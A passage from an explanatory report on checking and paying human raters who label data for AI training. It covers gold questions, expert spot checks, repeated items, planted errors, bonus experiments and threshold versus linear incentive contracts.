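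These versions warned workers that poor results could exclude them from future tasks. Replacing the warning with a bonus made no significant difference. The researchers then built an improved version, which displayed each worker's running accuracy, paid bonuses at two levels of quality, and gave another gold photograph to anyone who failed one. It also blocked people who failed three in a row and had a low average. Gold photographs were frequent at first and later made up one in twenty photographs. Accuracy rose to 79.3%, a relative gain of about 7.5% over the ordinary version, and most of the improvement came on photographs with many faces.

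The improved version changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Some of the gain may have come from improving workers' skill by teaching them where the edge of a box should go. Some may have come from losing weaker workers, since many people left the visible-gold versions after a few photographs. The better boxes did not come from spending longer, since workers averaged 168 seconds per photograph in the improved version and 183 in the ordinary one.

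Showing raters the correct answers to test questions is harder to do well when the questions ask about preferences. A question about the outline of a face has a definite answer, but a rater who repeatedly sees the "right" answers to questions of taste may learn to predict the developer's taste. That is useful when the developer wants raters to apply its standard, but harmful when it wants to learn what people prefer.

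### From gold questions to the rest of the work

Developers use gold questions to infer how carefully raters work on the other items. This inference assumes that the answers to the gold questions are certain, that raters can't recognise these questions, and that care on them predicts care elsewhere.

The right answer is hardest to be sure of with preference labels, because careful people often disagree. Suppose a developer tested raters on ten comparisons, in each of which 60% of careful people prefer A, and counted A as the right answer. A careful rater would have only a 17% chance of choosing A at least eight times, so a pass mark of eight would fail about five careful raters in six, and those who passed would mostly have been lucky.

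One wrong answer in a ten-question key lowers a careful rater's chance of passing from 98.8% to about 93%, roughly the same drop as if the rater had guessed on a tenth of the items. Visible gold has an advantage here because raters who see the supposed answer can object to it.

Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using a reward model to find comparisons whose answers are certain. The model estimates the chance that people would prefer each response, and the developer keeps the pairs for which this chance is closest to 0 or 1. The researchers tried one such model on six collections of preference data. On most of them, when they looked only at the 10% of pairs with the most extreme estimates, the model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. Some of the selected answers could still be wrong, so they suggest that experts review the pairs. The experts should look for bias as well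 as mistakes. If a reward model has learned to favour long answers, its estimates will be most extreme for pairs in which one answer is much longer, and using those pairs as checks would reward raters for choosing the longer answer.

A rater who can recognise the gold questions can answer only those carefully. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that small gold sets can become recognisable. The same problem affects instructed attention checks, which survey researchers often use and which tell the respondent to select a particular answer. These catch people who do not read the question, but anyone who reads it can see that it is a test.

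The decline in the face-drawing experiment is a reason to doubt that care on gold questions predicts care elsewhere when all the gold questions come at the start. A rater who is fresh for the test may be tired an hour later. Spreading the gold questions through the batch deals with this, but it does not address raters who take care over some kinds of item and rush others.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this premise with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. Each person judged which of two responses was safer in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. Half of the participants got gold questions the researchers selected with a reward model. The other half got the same two comparisons with an added instruction to select a particular response, sometimes the less safe one. Everyone earned a fixed payment, and those who answered both gold questions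 correctly earned a bonus of half that amount.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven, both gold questions right | Accuracy on the other seven, at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions separated better raters from worse ones more sharply, which supports the idea that gold questions should resemble the rest of the work. But the difference is small. On seven comparisons, a gap of 11 points is about four-fifths of one answer, and 7 points is half of one. With 45 people in each half, split again by whether they passed, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

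The researchers suggest that the realistic questions may also have made people more careful, but the experiment does not show this. Everyone faced gold questions and could earn the bonus, so there was no group without gold questions for comparison. People who were careful, or good at the task, would tend to do well on both kinds of question even if the bonus had no effect on them.

### What easy questions leave out

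The seven other comparisons in the Prolific experiment were also fairly clear, because the researchers could not have scored the answers otherwise. So the experiment shows that performance on very clear items predicts performance on fairly clear ones, but not whether it predicts performance on close comparisons.

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude from their theory that gold questions should have certain answers and follow the same distribution as the rest of the work. Developers can't meet both requirements if most of the work consists of close calls, because the comparisons with the most certain answers are then unusual.

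Suppose a rater skims, reading only the first few lines of each response. The skimmer gets 95% of clear comparisons right, compared with 98% for a rater who reads everything. On subtle comparisons, the skimmer gets 55% right and the careful rater 75%. With ten clear gold questions and a pass mark of eight, the skimmer passes 98.8% of the time and the careful rater 99.9%. The test therefore almost never detects skimming, even though skimming removes most of the value of the subtle labels.

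The loss falls on close comparisons, where care matters most. When anyone can settle a comparison at a glance, the reward model can learn almost as much from hurried raters as from careful ones. Errors on close comparisons do more damage, as Wu's experiments with reversed labels showed. A rater who hands the clear questions to an AI will also usually pass the check.

However, a certain answer can still be hard to find. In the lease example, raters who read the exception correctly will agree on the answer, but those who skim will miss it. Programmatic gold can produce such questions if the developer places the altered fact near the end of a long response. These questions test whether raters read to the end and check what they read. They can't test judgments of style and tone that have no certain answer, and they cost more as the tasks get longer.

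### Expert spot checks and repeated items

A developer that doesn't know the correct answers for certain can ask an expert to review a random sample of each rater's labels. The sample comes from ordinary work, so it includes hard items and raters can't recognise which items will be checked. However, the expert's judgment is often just another opinion.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculate how many labels an expert would have to check to tell a fully careful rater from a less careful one. They make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the expert knows exactly what share of people would prefer each response. Even so, reasonable accuracy took between 100 and 500 checks in three of the four preference datasets. The fourth took far fewer because most of its comparisons were clear. A rater who produces 1,000 labels a week would need several hundred of them checked. Liu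 and colleagues point out that a company that can afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

A real expert knows only their own view. In Liu and colleagues' model, where careless raters flip a coin,

chance that the rater agrees with the expert = ½ + ½ × diligence × clarity.

Clarity is the average of 4 × (*p* − ½) × (*q* − ½), where *p* is the chance that a careful rater prefers response A and *q* is the chance that the expert does. If both chances are 90%, clarity is 0.64, and a careful rater agrees with the expert 82% of the time, while a coin-flipper agrees 50% of the time. About 20 checks are then enough to tell the two raters apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction. If both chances are 60%, clarity is 0.04, and the careful rater agrees with the expert just 52% of the time. Telling the two apart with the same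 risk of error then takes nearly 7,000 checks.

The model fits questions of taste better than tasks that involve facts, where it is too pessimistic. An expert who finds an exception in a lease, for example, can show that the rater's label was wrong, which is more informative than a difference of opinion.

Liu and colleagues propose a self-consistency check as an alternative. The developer shows the rater some items twice, well apart, and counts how often the two labels match. Nobody needs to know the right answer, and a rater with unusual tastes does not lose marks for them. The formula is similar:

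chance that the rater repeats a label = ½ + ½ × diligence × steadiness.

Steadiness is 1 if a careful rater always gives the same answer when an item is repeated, and 0 if the second answer matches the first no more often than a coin flip would. When steadiness is greater than clarity, each repeated item gives more information about diligence than an expert's review of one item. Repeats therefore work better when people disagree with one another but each person's views are stable.

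Liu and colleagues expect careful raters to be steady, but the evidence is mixed. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices, which implies a steadiness of 0.36 if they were fully careful both times. That is higher than the clarity of comparisons that split people 60 to 40 (0.04) but lower than that of comparisons that split them 90 to 10 (0.64). On this rough estimate, repeating questions would work better for close calls, and expert review would work better for clear ones.

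The developer also has to know how often careful raters give the same label when a question is repeated, or it cannot tell unsteady preferences from carelessness. Slight carelessness is still hard to detect this way. If a careful rater gives the same label 90% of the time, about a dozen repeats will expose someone who flips a coin on every item, but it takes about 200 to identify someone who flips a coin on a fifth of them. Each repeat takes as much of the rater's time as a new label.

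The most serious flaw in self-consistency checks is that many shortcuts produce consistent answers. A rater who always picks the longer response will repeat every label and score higher than a careful person who sometimes changes their mind. Swapping the positions of the two responses when the question is repeated exposes raters who always press the same button, but not those who follow length or format. A rater who remembers the first answer can also repeat it without thinking again. Self-consistency checks are best at catching random clicking, and a developer would still need gold questions in which cues such as length and format don't predict the correct answer to catch the shortcuts that raters share.

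### Rare mistakes and planted errors

Some raters look for mistakes that seldom occur, for instance when they review other people's labels or check the answers of a model that is usually right. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that used an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed targets four times as often when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did.

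*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes later evidence of the same pattern from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Targets in cancer screening and baggage checks appear in well under 1% of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). All of this research concerns searching images. It is reasonable to expect a similar effect when people read long answers for factual errors, but reading may differ.

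People miss rare targets even when they are trying, so stronger incentives may not solve the problem. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased the detection of rare targets was giving people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. This also produced more false alarms.

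Airports use a related method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag, and afterwards tells the screener that the threat was not real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this makes threats seem more common, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. At many airports, screeners who detect too few of the images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The images serve as gold questions and also help screeners stay alert. An AI developer could do the same by planting errors in otherwise sound responses for raters to find.

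Experiments suggest that planting targets helps people notice similar ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed 250 ordinary displays with 50 extra ones that contained a T and were followed by feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

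In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. A version with eye tracking helped explain why. Planted targets raised detection from 68% to 76% because people looked earlier at shapes that resembled the target planted most often, though they did not inspect more of the display before giving up. If raters respond the same way, planting wrong dates will help them find wrong dates but may not help them find missing warnings or faulty reasoning. A developer would have to know in advance which kinds of error it most wants raters to find.

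Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result. They compared two ways of screening simulated mammograms with roughly the same workload. Either two people viewed each image, or one person did and spent the time saved on planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With the more realistic images, planting raised both detections and false alarms, but people were about equally good at telling targets from harmless shapes under both methods. Planting had mainly made them more willing to report a target. Only 14 people did the initial viewing in each experiment, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The comparison was also more demanding than Becker and colleagues', because the alternative to planting was a second viewer.

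If a second rater checks every reported error, a first rater who reports errors more readily may be worth having despite the extra false alarms. If the reports go straight into the training data, those false alarms will train the model to treat some correct answers as wrong.

Planting errors at this rate also requires many extra responses. If 2% of responses already contain a real error, a developer would have to add about 45 faulty responses to a batch of 60 to raise the share with errors to 44%. Raising it to 10% would take only five or six.

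Planted errors must also look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners judge 600 of the projected images from their own airport, where screeners detected 88% of such images. After correcting for the overrepresentation of missed images in the sample, they found that 34% looked artificial or depicted an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners who learn to spot the artificial images could score well without getting better at finding real threats. An error inserted into a model's answer can also stand out if its style does not match the surrounding text.

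## Whether higher pay and bonuses produce better judgments

Gold questions and planted errors give a developer a rough measure of each rater's work that it can use to set pay. Extra money might lead raters to complete more tasks or to take more care over each one, but only more care would improve careless labels. The developer must also choose between raising everyone's pay and offering the same sum only for good work. Most experiments on pay used short online tasks with known answers. Their results appear to conflict, partly because the experiments tested different things.

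### More pay and more work

In 2009 Mason and Watts ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's market for small online jobs. According to The Penn Gazette, which covered a lecture by Watts, they shuffled traffic-camera pictures taken two seconds apart and paid people at three different levels to put them back in order. People did more of this work when it paid more, but they were no more accurate, even though the researchers had promised a bonus for accuracy. With higher pay, the people who sorted badly mostly handed in more bad work.

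Mason and Watts suggest that workers judge fair pay by what they are offered. When asked afterwards what the work was worth, people at every pay level named a sum higher than they had received, so those who earned more felt no better rewarded. This explanation is incomplete, because the same people did more tasks when they were paid more.

The basis for payment made more difference than the amount. A quota, which pays only for a finished set of items, produced better work for less money than a piece rate, which pays for each item. Piece rates can reward haste. Suppose a rater earns $2 per comparison and can do as many as they like. They would earn $24 an hour working carefully at five minutes each, or $120 working carelessly at one minute each. Doubling the rate to $4 doubles the gap from $96 an hour to $192, which makes carelessness more tempting unless the developer also checks the labels.

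Some bonuses do not depend on the quality of the work. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of people who make decisions with AI, found that earlier studies had paid bonuses for performance, for completing the task, or at random. A completion bonus may encourage a rater to finish a batch, but it gives them no reason to read each item carefully.

### Paying everyone more or paying for good work

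Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, compared conditional and unconditional pay directly. They had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 spelling mistakes inserted. All accepted the job for a base payment of $0.50. Some then learned that they would get another $1 whatever they did, and others that they would get it if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. The rest heard nothing about a bonus.

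Workers found an average of 1.3 more mistakes with either the conditional or the unconditional bonus than with no bonus, which is 6.5% of the mistakes in the article. But the conditional bonus was much cheaper, because only about half of the workers earned it. Total pay averaged $0.97 per worker, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the extra dollar. Each additional mistake cost about $0.36 with the conditional bonus and $0.77 with the unconditional one.

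In another experiment, workers looked at 20 pairs of images and said whether the images in each pair were identical. Ho and colleagues first recruited people willing to hear about future jobs, then randomly assigned 800 of them to four versions of the task so that workers couldn't choose the best-paid one. One version paid $0.50 and another paid $1.50. A third advertised $0.50 and added a surprise $1 after the worker accepted. The last paid $0.50, plus $1 for getting at least 80% of the pairs right.

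More unconditional pay improved the work here too, but the conditional bonus did better than all three other versions. Whether the extra pay came as a surprise made no difference. In an earlier study by Gilchrist and colleagues, however, people who accepted $3 an hour for a job of about three hours and then got a raise to $4 did better work than people hired at $4. Ho and colleagues' tasks took less than nine minutes on average, so gratitude for a raise may matter more in longer jobs.

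### Why unconditional pay can improve work

It is surprising that an extra dollar with no conditions makes workers proofread more carefully. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers never regard their pay as fully guaranteed. Employers on Mechanical Turk can reject work, which leaves the worker unpaid for it and lowers their approval rating. Few employers say what they will accept, so workers have to guess. Ordinary pay therefore depends partly on quality, and a higher payment gives workers more to lose if their work is rejected.

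The proofreading trial tested this idea by guaranteeing half of the workers their base pay if they found at least one mistake. The first mistake was near the top of the article, so this took almost no effort. With the guarantee, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes, and workers with the unconditional bonus found 1.3 fewer. Removing the risk of rejection thus reduced the number of mistakes found by about as much as the extra dollar increased it. The guarantee made no significant difference to workers with the conditional bonus, who already had a target.

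A promise to pay for one mistake may also have suggested that the employer did not expect much. If so, some of the decline came from a lower standard rather than from greater security.

Ho and colleagues put the worker's uncertainty into a formula:

expected benefit = base pay × chance of receiving it + bonus × chance of receiving it − cost of the effort.

Both chances are the worker's own estimates, and both can rise with the quality of the work. In the standard economic model, base pay is certain, so raising it has no effect on effort.

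In the earlier batch of 60 comparisons, care costs the rater $80 worth of time. If the batch pays $100 and the rater expects the vendor to accept careful work every time and careless work 60% of the time, care raises expected pay by $40, which is too little to justify the effort. If the batch paid $200, care would raise expected pay by $80, just enough to cover the extra time. But if the rater believes the vendor accepts everything, no increase in base pay would make care worthwhile.

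Higher pay may not have improved accuracy in Mason and Watts's experiment because, as Ho and colleagues point out, the instructions may have shown workers what the researchers expected, leaving less uncertainty for higher pay to affect. In other studies that found no effect, the tasks were so easy that people did them well even for low pay. These explanations are plausible, but Ho and colleagues proposed them after the fact and did not rerun the earlier experiments.

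### Bonuses too small to notice

Ho and colleagues repeated the proofreading task with no bonus and with bonuses of $0.05, $0.50 and $1. The $0.05 bonus had little or no effect. Across the whole range, workers found 1.4 more mistakes per extra dollar of bonus, but the gains shrank as the bonus grew.

This pattern helps explain two earlier results that seemed to count against bonuses. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, compared fourteen social, financial and mixed schemes and found little difference between most of them, but their bonuses were only $0.03 on base pay of $0.30. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that the size of a bonus affected neither quality nor effort. Their bonuses ranged from $0.04 to $0.32 on base pay of $0.01, so even the smallest was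 four times the base pay, and they had no group without a bonus. Ho and colleagues argue that the bonuses in the first study were too small to matter, and that those in the second may all have been large enough to have an effect.

Yin and colleagues also had people do two similar tasks in a row. Quality and effort rose when the bonus was larger for the second task than for the first, and fell when it was smaller. A developer that raises bonuses for an urgent project may therefore get worse work when it lowers them again.

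Two of Shaw and colleagues' fourteen schemes did make answers more accurate. One threatened to cut workers' pay if their answers disagreed with other people's. The other used the Bayesian truth serum, a method that asks workers to predict their peers' answers and ties pay to those predictions. Thinking about other people's answers may have led workers to reconsider their own. But with so many schemes, chance is also a plausible explanation. If a researcher compares thirteen schemes that have no effect with a control group, and counts any result with less than a 5% chance of arising by luck, at least one scheme will look effective about half the time. The results were promising, but they needed repeating on other tasks.

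The standard for earning a bonus also affects how hard people try. Ho and colleagues offered the $1 bonus to workers who found 25%, 75% or 100% of the mistakes that other workers had found. The 25% and 75% standards led workers to find 1.1 and 1.2 more mistakes, respectively, although the evidence for the 25% standard is weaker. Requiring 100% brought no clear improvement, possibly because some workers gave up.

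A fourth version offered the $1 for finding five mistakes. Because the article contained 20, this was nearly the same standard as 25%. But workers given the fixed number found 1.9 fewer mistakes than those given the percentage, and about 0.8 fewer than workers with no bonus. Workers did not know how many mistakes the article contained, so those given the percentage may have assumed they needed more than five, while those given the fixed number knew that five was enough.

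### Tasks where effort helps

Bonuses can improve work only on tasks where trying harder produces better results. These tasks are called effort-responsive. Ho and colleagues took the idea from Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 papers, which found that conditional pay improved performance on effort-responsive memory, clerical and problem-solving tasks. To test the idea online, Ho and colleagues added two transcription tasks with the same $0.50 base pay and $1 bonus.

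| Task | Standard for the $1 bonus | Effect of the bonus | Did people who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 75% of the mistakes others found | 1.3 more mistakes found | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes per minute |
| Comparing images | 80% of 20 pairs | More correct answers than with any unconditional pay | Yes, by 0.17 pairs per minute |
| Transcribing handwriting | 90% of the words in one of two images | No significant change | No clear relationship |
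| Transcribing accented speech | 80%, 85% or 90% of the words in half of the clips | No significant change at any standard | No clear relationship |

The bonus failed to improve accuracy on the two transcription tasks for different reasons. Without a bonus, workers already transcribed 95.2% of the handwriting correctly, which left little room for improvement. They transcribed only 75.4% of the speech correctly, but listening again may not help a person who can't make out a word in an unfamiliar accent.

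Ho and colleagues recommend testing for effort-responsiveness before offering a bonus. The employer runs a small pilot at fixed pay and plots the quality of each person's work against the time they took. If people who took longer did clearly better, a bonus may help, and the employer can decide whether the improvement is worth the cost.

The test is easy to run but can mislead. It rests on a correlation across only four tasks, and time is a poor measure of effort when people take breaks. Slower workers may also do better because they are more conscientious or more experienced, not because they take more time. A developer could get firmer evidence by asking a randomly chosen group of raters to spend longer on each item.

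With preference labels, the test can even give the wrong answer. De Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed with each other had read more slowly than raters who agreed, probably because their choices were harder. A developer who plotted agreement against time could conclude that effort makes labels worse. Giving every rater the same items would prevent this, but the developer would still need a trustworthy measure of quality, such as gold questions that take some effort to answer.

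Extra effort can improve judgments more when instructions are clear. For *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people sort 100 photographs of building entrances by whether a wheelchair user could get in. One group had detailed rules about steps, doorsteps and ramps, a second had less complete rules, and a third had only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Everyone earned £4.50, and half could earn another £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right.

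The bonus raised average accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, and people who could earn it spent 27% longer on each photograph. The detailed rules had a much larger effect, raising accuracy to 85.6%, compared with 74.9% under the general standard. The bonus had a significant effect only on people with the detailed rules. Only in that group was taking longer associated with higher accuracy, presumably because they knew what to look for. However, the researchers marked everyone's answers using the detailed rules, so some of the advantage came from seeing the marking scheme. People with the general standard could not have known, for example, that a ramp without a handrail would count as a barrier.

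The bonus may also have done little because the test was short. A person who raises their accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1% increases their chance of getting at least eight out of ten right from about 62% to 68%. With a £3 bonus, that increase is worth about 17p on average.

### Small payments that backfire

A small bonus may produce worse work than no bonus. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, found that people offered a little money for good performance did worse than people offered none. *Pay Enough* (1998), the working-paper version, lists every participant's result. In one experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa received 60 shekels, then about $17, for attending a session where they took a 50-question reasoning test. Some also earned money for each correct answer.

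| Payment per correct answer | Average number correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekels (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

In a second experiment, pairs of high-school students collected money for charity door to door. On average, pairs paid no commission collected 239 shekels, those paid a 1% commission collected 154, and those paid 10% collected 219.

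The evidence that small payments lower performance is weaker than the paper's fame suggests. If small payments had no effect, gaps this large would appear in about one experiment in ten, but both experiments found a drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Much of the difference came from students who barely tried. Eight of the 40 students paid 0.1 shekels per correct answer got none right, compared with four of the 40 paid nothing per answer. Among students who got at least 16 right, the gap narrowed to 30.7 with the small payment against 33.1 without it, and was no longer significant.

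Most people do not expect small payments to backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini offered 53 other students one shekel for each correct answer a test-taker gave, and let them choose whether to give the test-taker a tenth of it. Forty-six chose to share, which at the averages in the table would have left them with about 21 shekels instead of 28.

In *Work for Image and Work for Pay*, Dessí and Rustichini (2011) later tested two explanations for the effect. The first is that payment shapes what people think the activity is for, so a tiny payment makes a test of ability or a good deed seem like a badly paid job. The second is that people infer something from the payment about the task or about themselves, for instance that the employer thinks the task is unpleasant. The first explanation fitted their results better overall.

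These results may be relevant to raters, even though raters already work for money, because the Haifa students were also getting a fixed fee. The small payment was a bonus worth at most 5 shekels, or 8% of that fee. The smallest bonuses in Ho and colleagues' and Shaw and colleagues' experiments were each 10% of base pay. Those bonuses did little to improve the work, but neither study reports that they made it worse. Mechanical Turk workers may have seen the task as paid work from the start, and they risked rejection if they stopped trying, whereas the students only had to stay until the end.

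The type of work probably matters too. According to Laux and colleagues, several reviews of past experiments found that financial incentives improve performance on dull work, but their findings on interesting work conflict. A very small bonus for routine comparisons is therefore more likely to waste money than to do harm. The risk of harm may be greater with experts who rate AI outputs partly out of curiosity or professional pride.

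### Pay and the rating of AI outputs

Few experiments have varied pay and measured its effect on preference labels or other ratings of AI outputs. Liu, Cai and colleagues' experiment with gold questions used preference labels, but it offered everyone the same bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus helped.

If the same raters improve after being offered a bonus, the bonus may not be the reason, because raters can also get better with practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had raters from Prolific check the accuracy of individual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Raters without AI help got 75.1% of the sentences right in the first round of experiments and 82.7% in a later round with the same pool of raters. The researchers credit practice, but the raters had also slowed down, from about 25 ratings an hour to an average of 13 across versions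 with and without AI help. Some of the improvement may have come from taking more time.

*ChatBench* (2025) reports a small gain from a bonus on a related task, in which people answered test questions alone or with an AI's help. The researchers paid $5 for completing the task in one trial run and added a small bonus for correct answers in the next. On mathematics questions, accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 combinations of question set, AI model and way of answering. Conversations with the AI were also slightly longer. The runs took place one after the other, so something besides the bonus may have changed between them. The researchers also worried that a bonus would tempt people to look up the answers or ask ChatGPT, but saw no sign that anyone had.

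The results of these experiments are hard to apply to professional rating. All of the experiments scored answers against a key, which most preference labels lack. The tasks in Ho and colleagues' and Laux and colleagues' experiments took minutes, too little time for the boredom and fatigue of a working day to build up. The bonuses were also very large relative to base pay. In the proofreading trial, a $1 bonus was twice the base pay and raised the share of mistakes found by 6.5 percentage points. For a lawyer who earns $300 an hour, the equivalent bonus would be $600 an hour, and nobody has tested whether a proportionally smaller bonus would influence someone on that income.

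The experiments also held the workforce fixed. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned workers to different payments so that higher pay could not attract different people. When a developer raises its rates, the applicants change too. Better pay may attract people who understand leases or tax law, which could improve the labels even if no rater tries harder. It also makes the work more appealing to people with false credentials, like the spammers on Scale AI's project for Google, so the benefit depends on how well the developer screens applicants.

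## How a bonus should depend on measured quality

A developer that pays for good work must choose how pay depends on the rater's score. Under a threshold contract, it pays a fixed bonus to each rater who reaches a pass mark. Under a linear contract, it adds the same amount for each right answer. It can also multiply the rater's pay after each right answer and cancel it after a wrong one. Economists and computer scientists have compared these rules mathematically. The best choice depends on how finely raters can adjust their effort and how much they dislike risk.

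### The model

Liu and colleagues and Liu, Cai and colleagues both use the principal-agent model, the standard way to analyse hiring someone whose effort is hidden. The developer first announces a contract. The rater reads it and chooses a level of diligence, *d*, between 0 and 1. The developer then checks *n* items, and the contract converts the results into a payment, *w*. The two sides want different things:

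rater's benefit = *G*(*w*) − *E*(*d*)

developer's benefit = *V*(*d*) − *w*

Here *G* is the satisfaction the rater gets from the money, *E* is the burden of the effort on the rater, and *V* is the value of the labels to the developer. The model assumes that each extra dollar brings the rater less satisfaction than the one before. It also assumes that each step up in diligence adds at least as much to the rater's burden as the previous step did, and adds no more to the labels' value than the previous step did.

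The developer wants the contract that gives it the largest average benefit, provided that the rater is willing to accept the job and that the intended level of diligence is the rater's best choice. Both papers measure a contract by its shortfall, which is how much worse the developer does than it would if it could see *d* and pay for it directly.

### The bonus for one batch

Take again the batch of 60 comparisons, with ten gold questions of which a careful rater gets 95% right. By the earlier condition for care, the bonus that deters a lapse is at least

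value of the time saved ÷ fall in the chance of passing.

| Lapse | Time saved | Smallest bonus, pass mark 8 of 10 | Smallest bonus, pass mark 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing on every item | $80 | $86 | $89 |
| Guessing on half | $40 | $75 | $55 |
| Guessing on a tenth | $8 | $159 | $50 |
| Guessing on one item | $1.33 | about $250 | $57 |

When the pass mark is eight, deterring a rater from guessing on a single item takes a larger bonus than deterring heavier guessing. A rater can make two mistakes and still pass, so guessing on one item lowers the chance of passing by only half a percentage point. Once heavier guessing has used up that margin, each further guess lowers the chance by much more.

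A $100 bonus from the developer would be enough to deter both random clicking and guessing on half the items. But a rater who knew the odds and cared only about money would still guess on about seven of the 60. This would save $9.33 worth of time and lower the chance of passing from 98.8% to 92.5%, an average loss of $6.31.

Raising the pass mark to nine removes most of the margin, so a bonus of $89 deters every lapse in the table. A careful rater earns the bonus 91% of the time, so with $19 of base pay, they make $100 per batch on average, the value of the five hours.

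The stricter test works this well only if the developer knows how accurate careful raters are. A careful but less skilled rater who gets 85% of gold questions right would win the bonus only 54% of the time. The $89 bonus would be worth $48 to this rater on average, less than the $80 worth of time saved by clicking at random. The bonus would have to be about $150 to make careful work pay better.

### Why risk matters

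If raters cared only about their average pay, one gold question would be enough. The developer could pay $109 for a right answer and charge the rater $69 for a wrong one. A careful rater would then average $100, and a random clicker would average the $20 that the hour of clicking is worth. Liu and colleagues show that a linear contract has no shortfall with such raters, however few items the developer checks.

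Few people would accept this offer, because one careful rater in 20 would work for five hours and end up owing $69. Raters who dislike risk want extra pay for taking it, and that extra pay produces the shortfall in the model.

Suppose a rater's satisfaction rises with the square root of their pay, so quadrupling their pay doubles their satisfaction. The contract with a pass mark of nine pays $100 on average, but is worth only as much to them as a guaranteed $97. With a pass mark of ten, the bonus must be $134 to deter random clicking, and careful raters miss it 40% of the time. If the developer adjusts the base pay to keep the average at $100, this contract is worth only as much to the rater as a guaranteed $85, so the developer would have to raise the pay to make up the difference.

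### What more checking buys

A linear contract can spread the same stakes over more questions. With ten gold questions, the developer could pay $17.80 for each right answer and subtract $69 from the total. A careful rater again averages $100, but one mistake now costs $17.80 instead of $178. A rater who guesses on any share of the items loses as much in expected pay as the saved time is worth, so paying slightly more per right answer deters small and large lapses equally.

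The next table compares the two contracts when each is just strong enough to deter guessing on any share of the items. The spread is the standard deviation of a careful rater's pay, which is roughly how far it typically differs from the average.

| Gold questions | Threshold contract | Spread | Linear contract | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $89 for 9 right | $25 | $17.80 per right answer | $12 |
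| 100 | $112 for 90 right | $12 | $1.78 per right answer | $4 |

The compensation a rater needs for risk grows roughly with the square of the spread in pay. Using ten times as many questions therefore cuts that compensation to a tenth under the linear contract, but only to a little under a quarter under the threshold contract.

Liu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when raters can choose any level of diligence. As the number of checked items *n* grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* for linear contracts and 1/√(*n* log *n*) for threshold contracts. If these formulas held exactly, going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the linear contract's shortfall to 25% of its former size and the threshold contract's to 44%. They also prove that no contract can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/*n*.

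Threshold contracts improve slowly with more checking because raters let their accuracy fall towards the pass mark. Suppose the developer uses 100 gold questions and sets the pass mark at 85. A fully careful rater almost never fails, but one who guesses on a tenth of the items still passes 97% of the time, so deterring that much guessing takes a bonus of about $300. More checking makes a rater who is well above the mark more certain of the bonus, so that rater can take less care with little risk of losing it.

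Liu and colleagues describe the incentive as a bell curve. A little more diligence raises the chance of a bonus most for raters whose quality is near the pass mark, and hardly at all for those far above or below it. With more checks, the curve becomes taller and narrower. Raters keep improving until the increase in their expected bonus no longer justifies the extra effort, and they stop slightly above the mark. To keep raters at a high level of care, the developer has to set the mark just below that level, so careful raters sometimes fail through bad luck.

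Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the threshold result to a broad class of quality measures, including scores for answers that raters write themselves. They contrast this setting with ordinary statistical testing, where changing the test does not change what is being tested. If a rater's diligence were fixed above the pass mark, the risk of failing would fall exponentially with the number of checks, but it falls much more slowly because raters adjust their diligence to the test.

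These results come from a theoretical model. Liu and colleagues support them with simulations based on real preference datasets, but no raters worked under either contract. The Prolific experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues did not include linear pay either.

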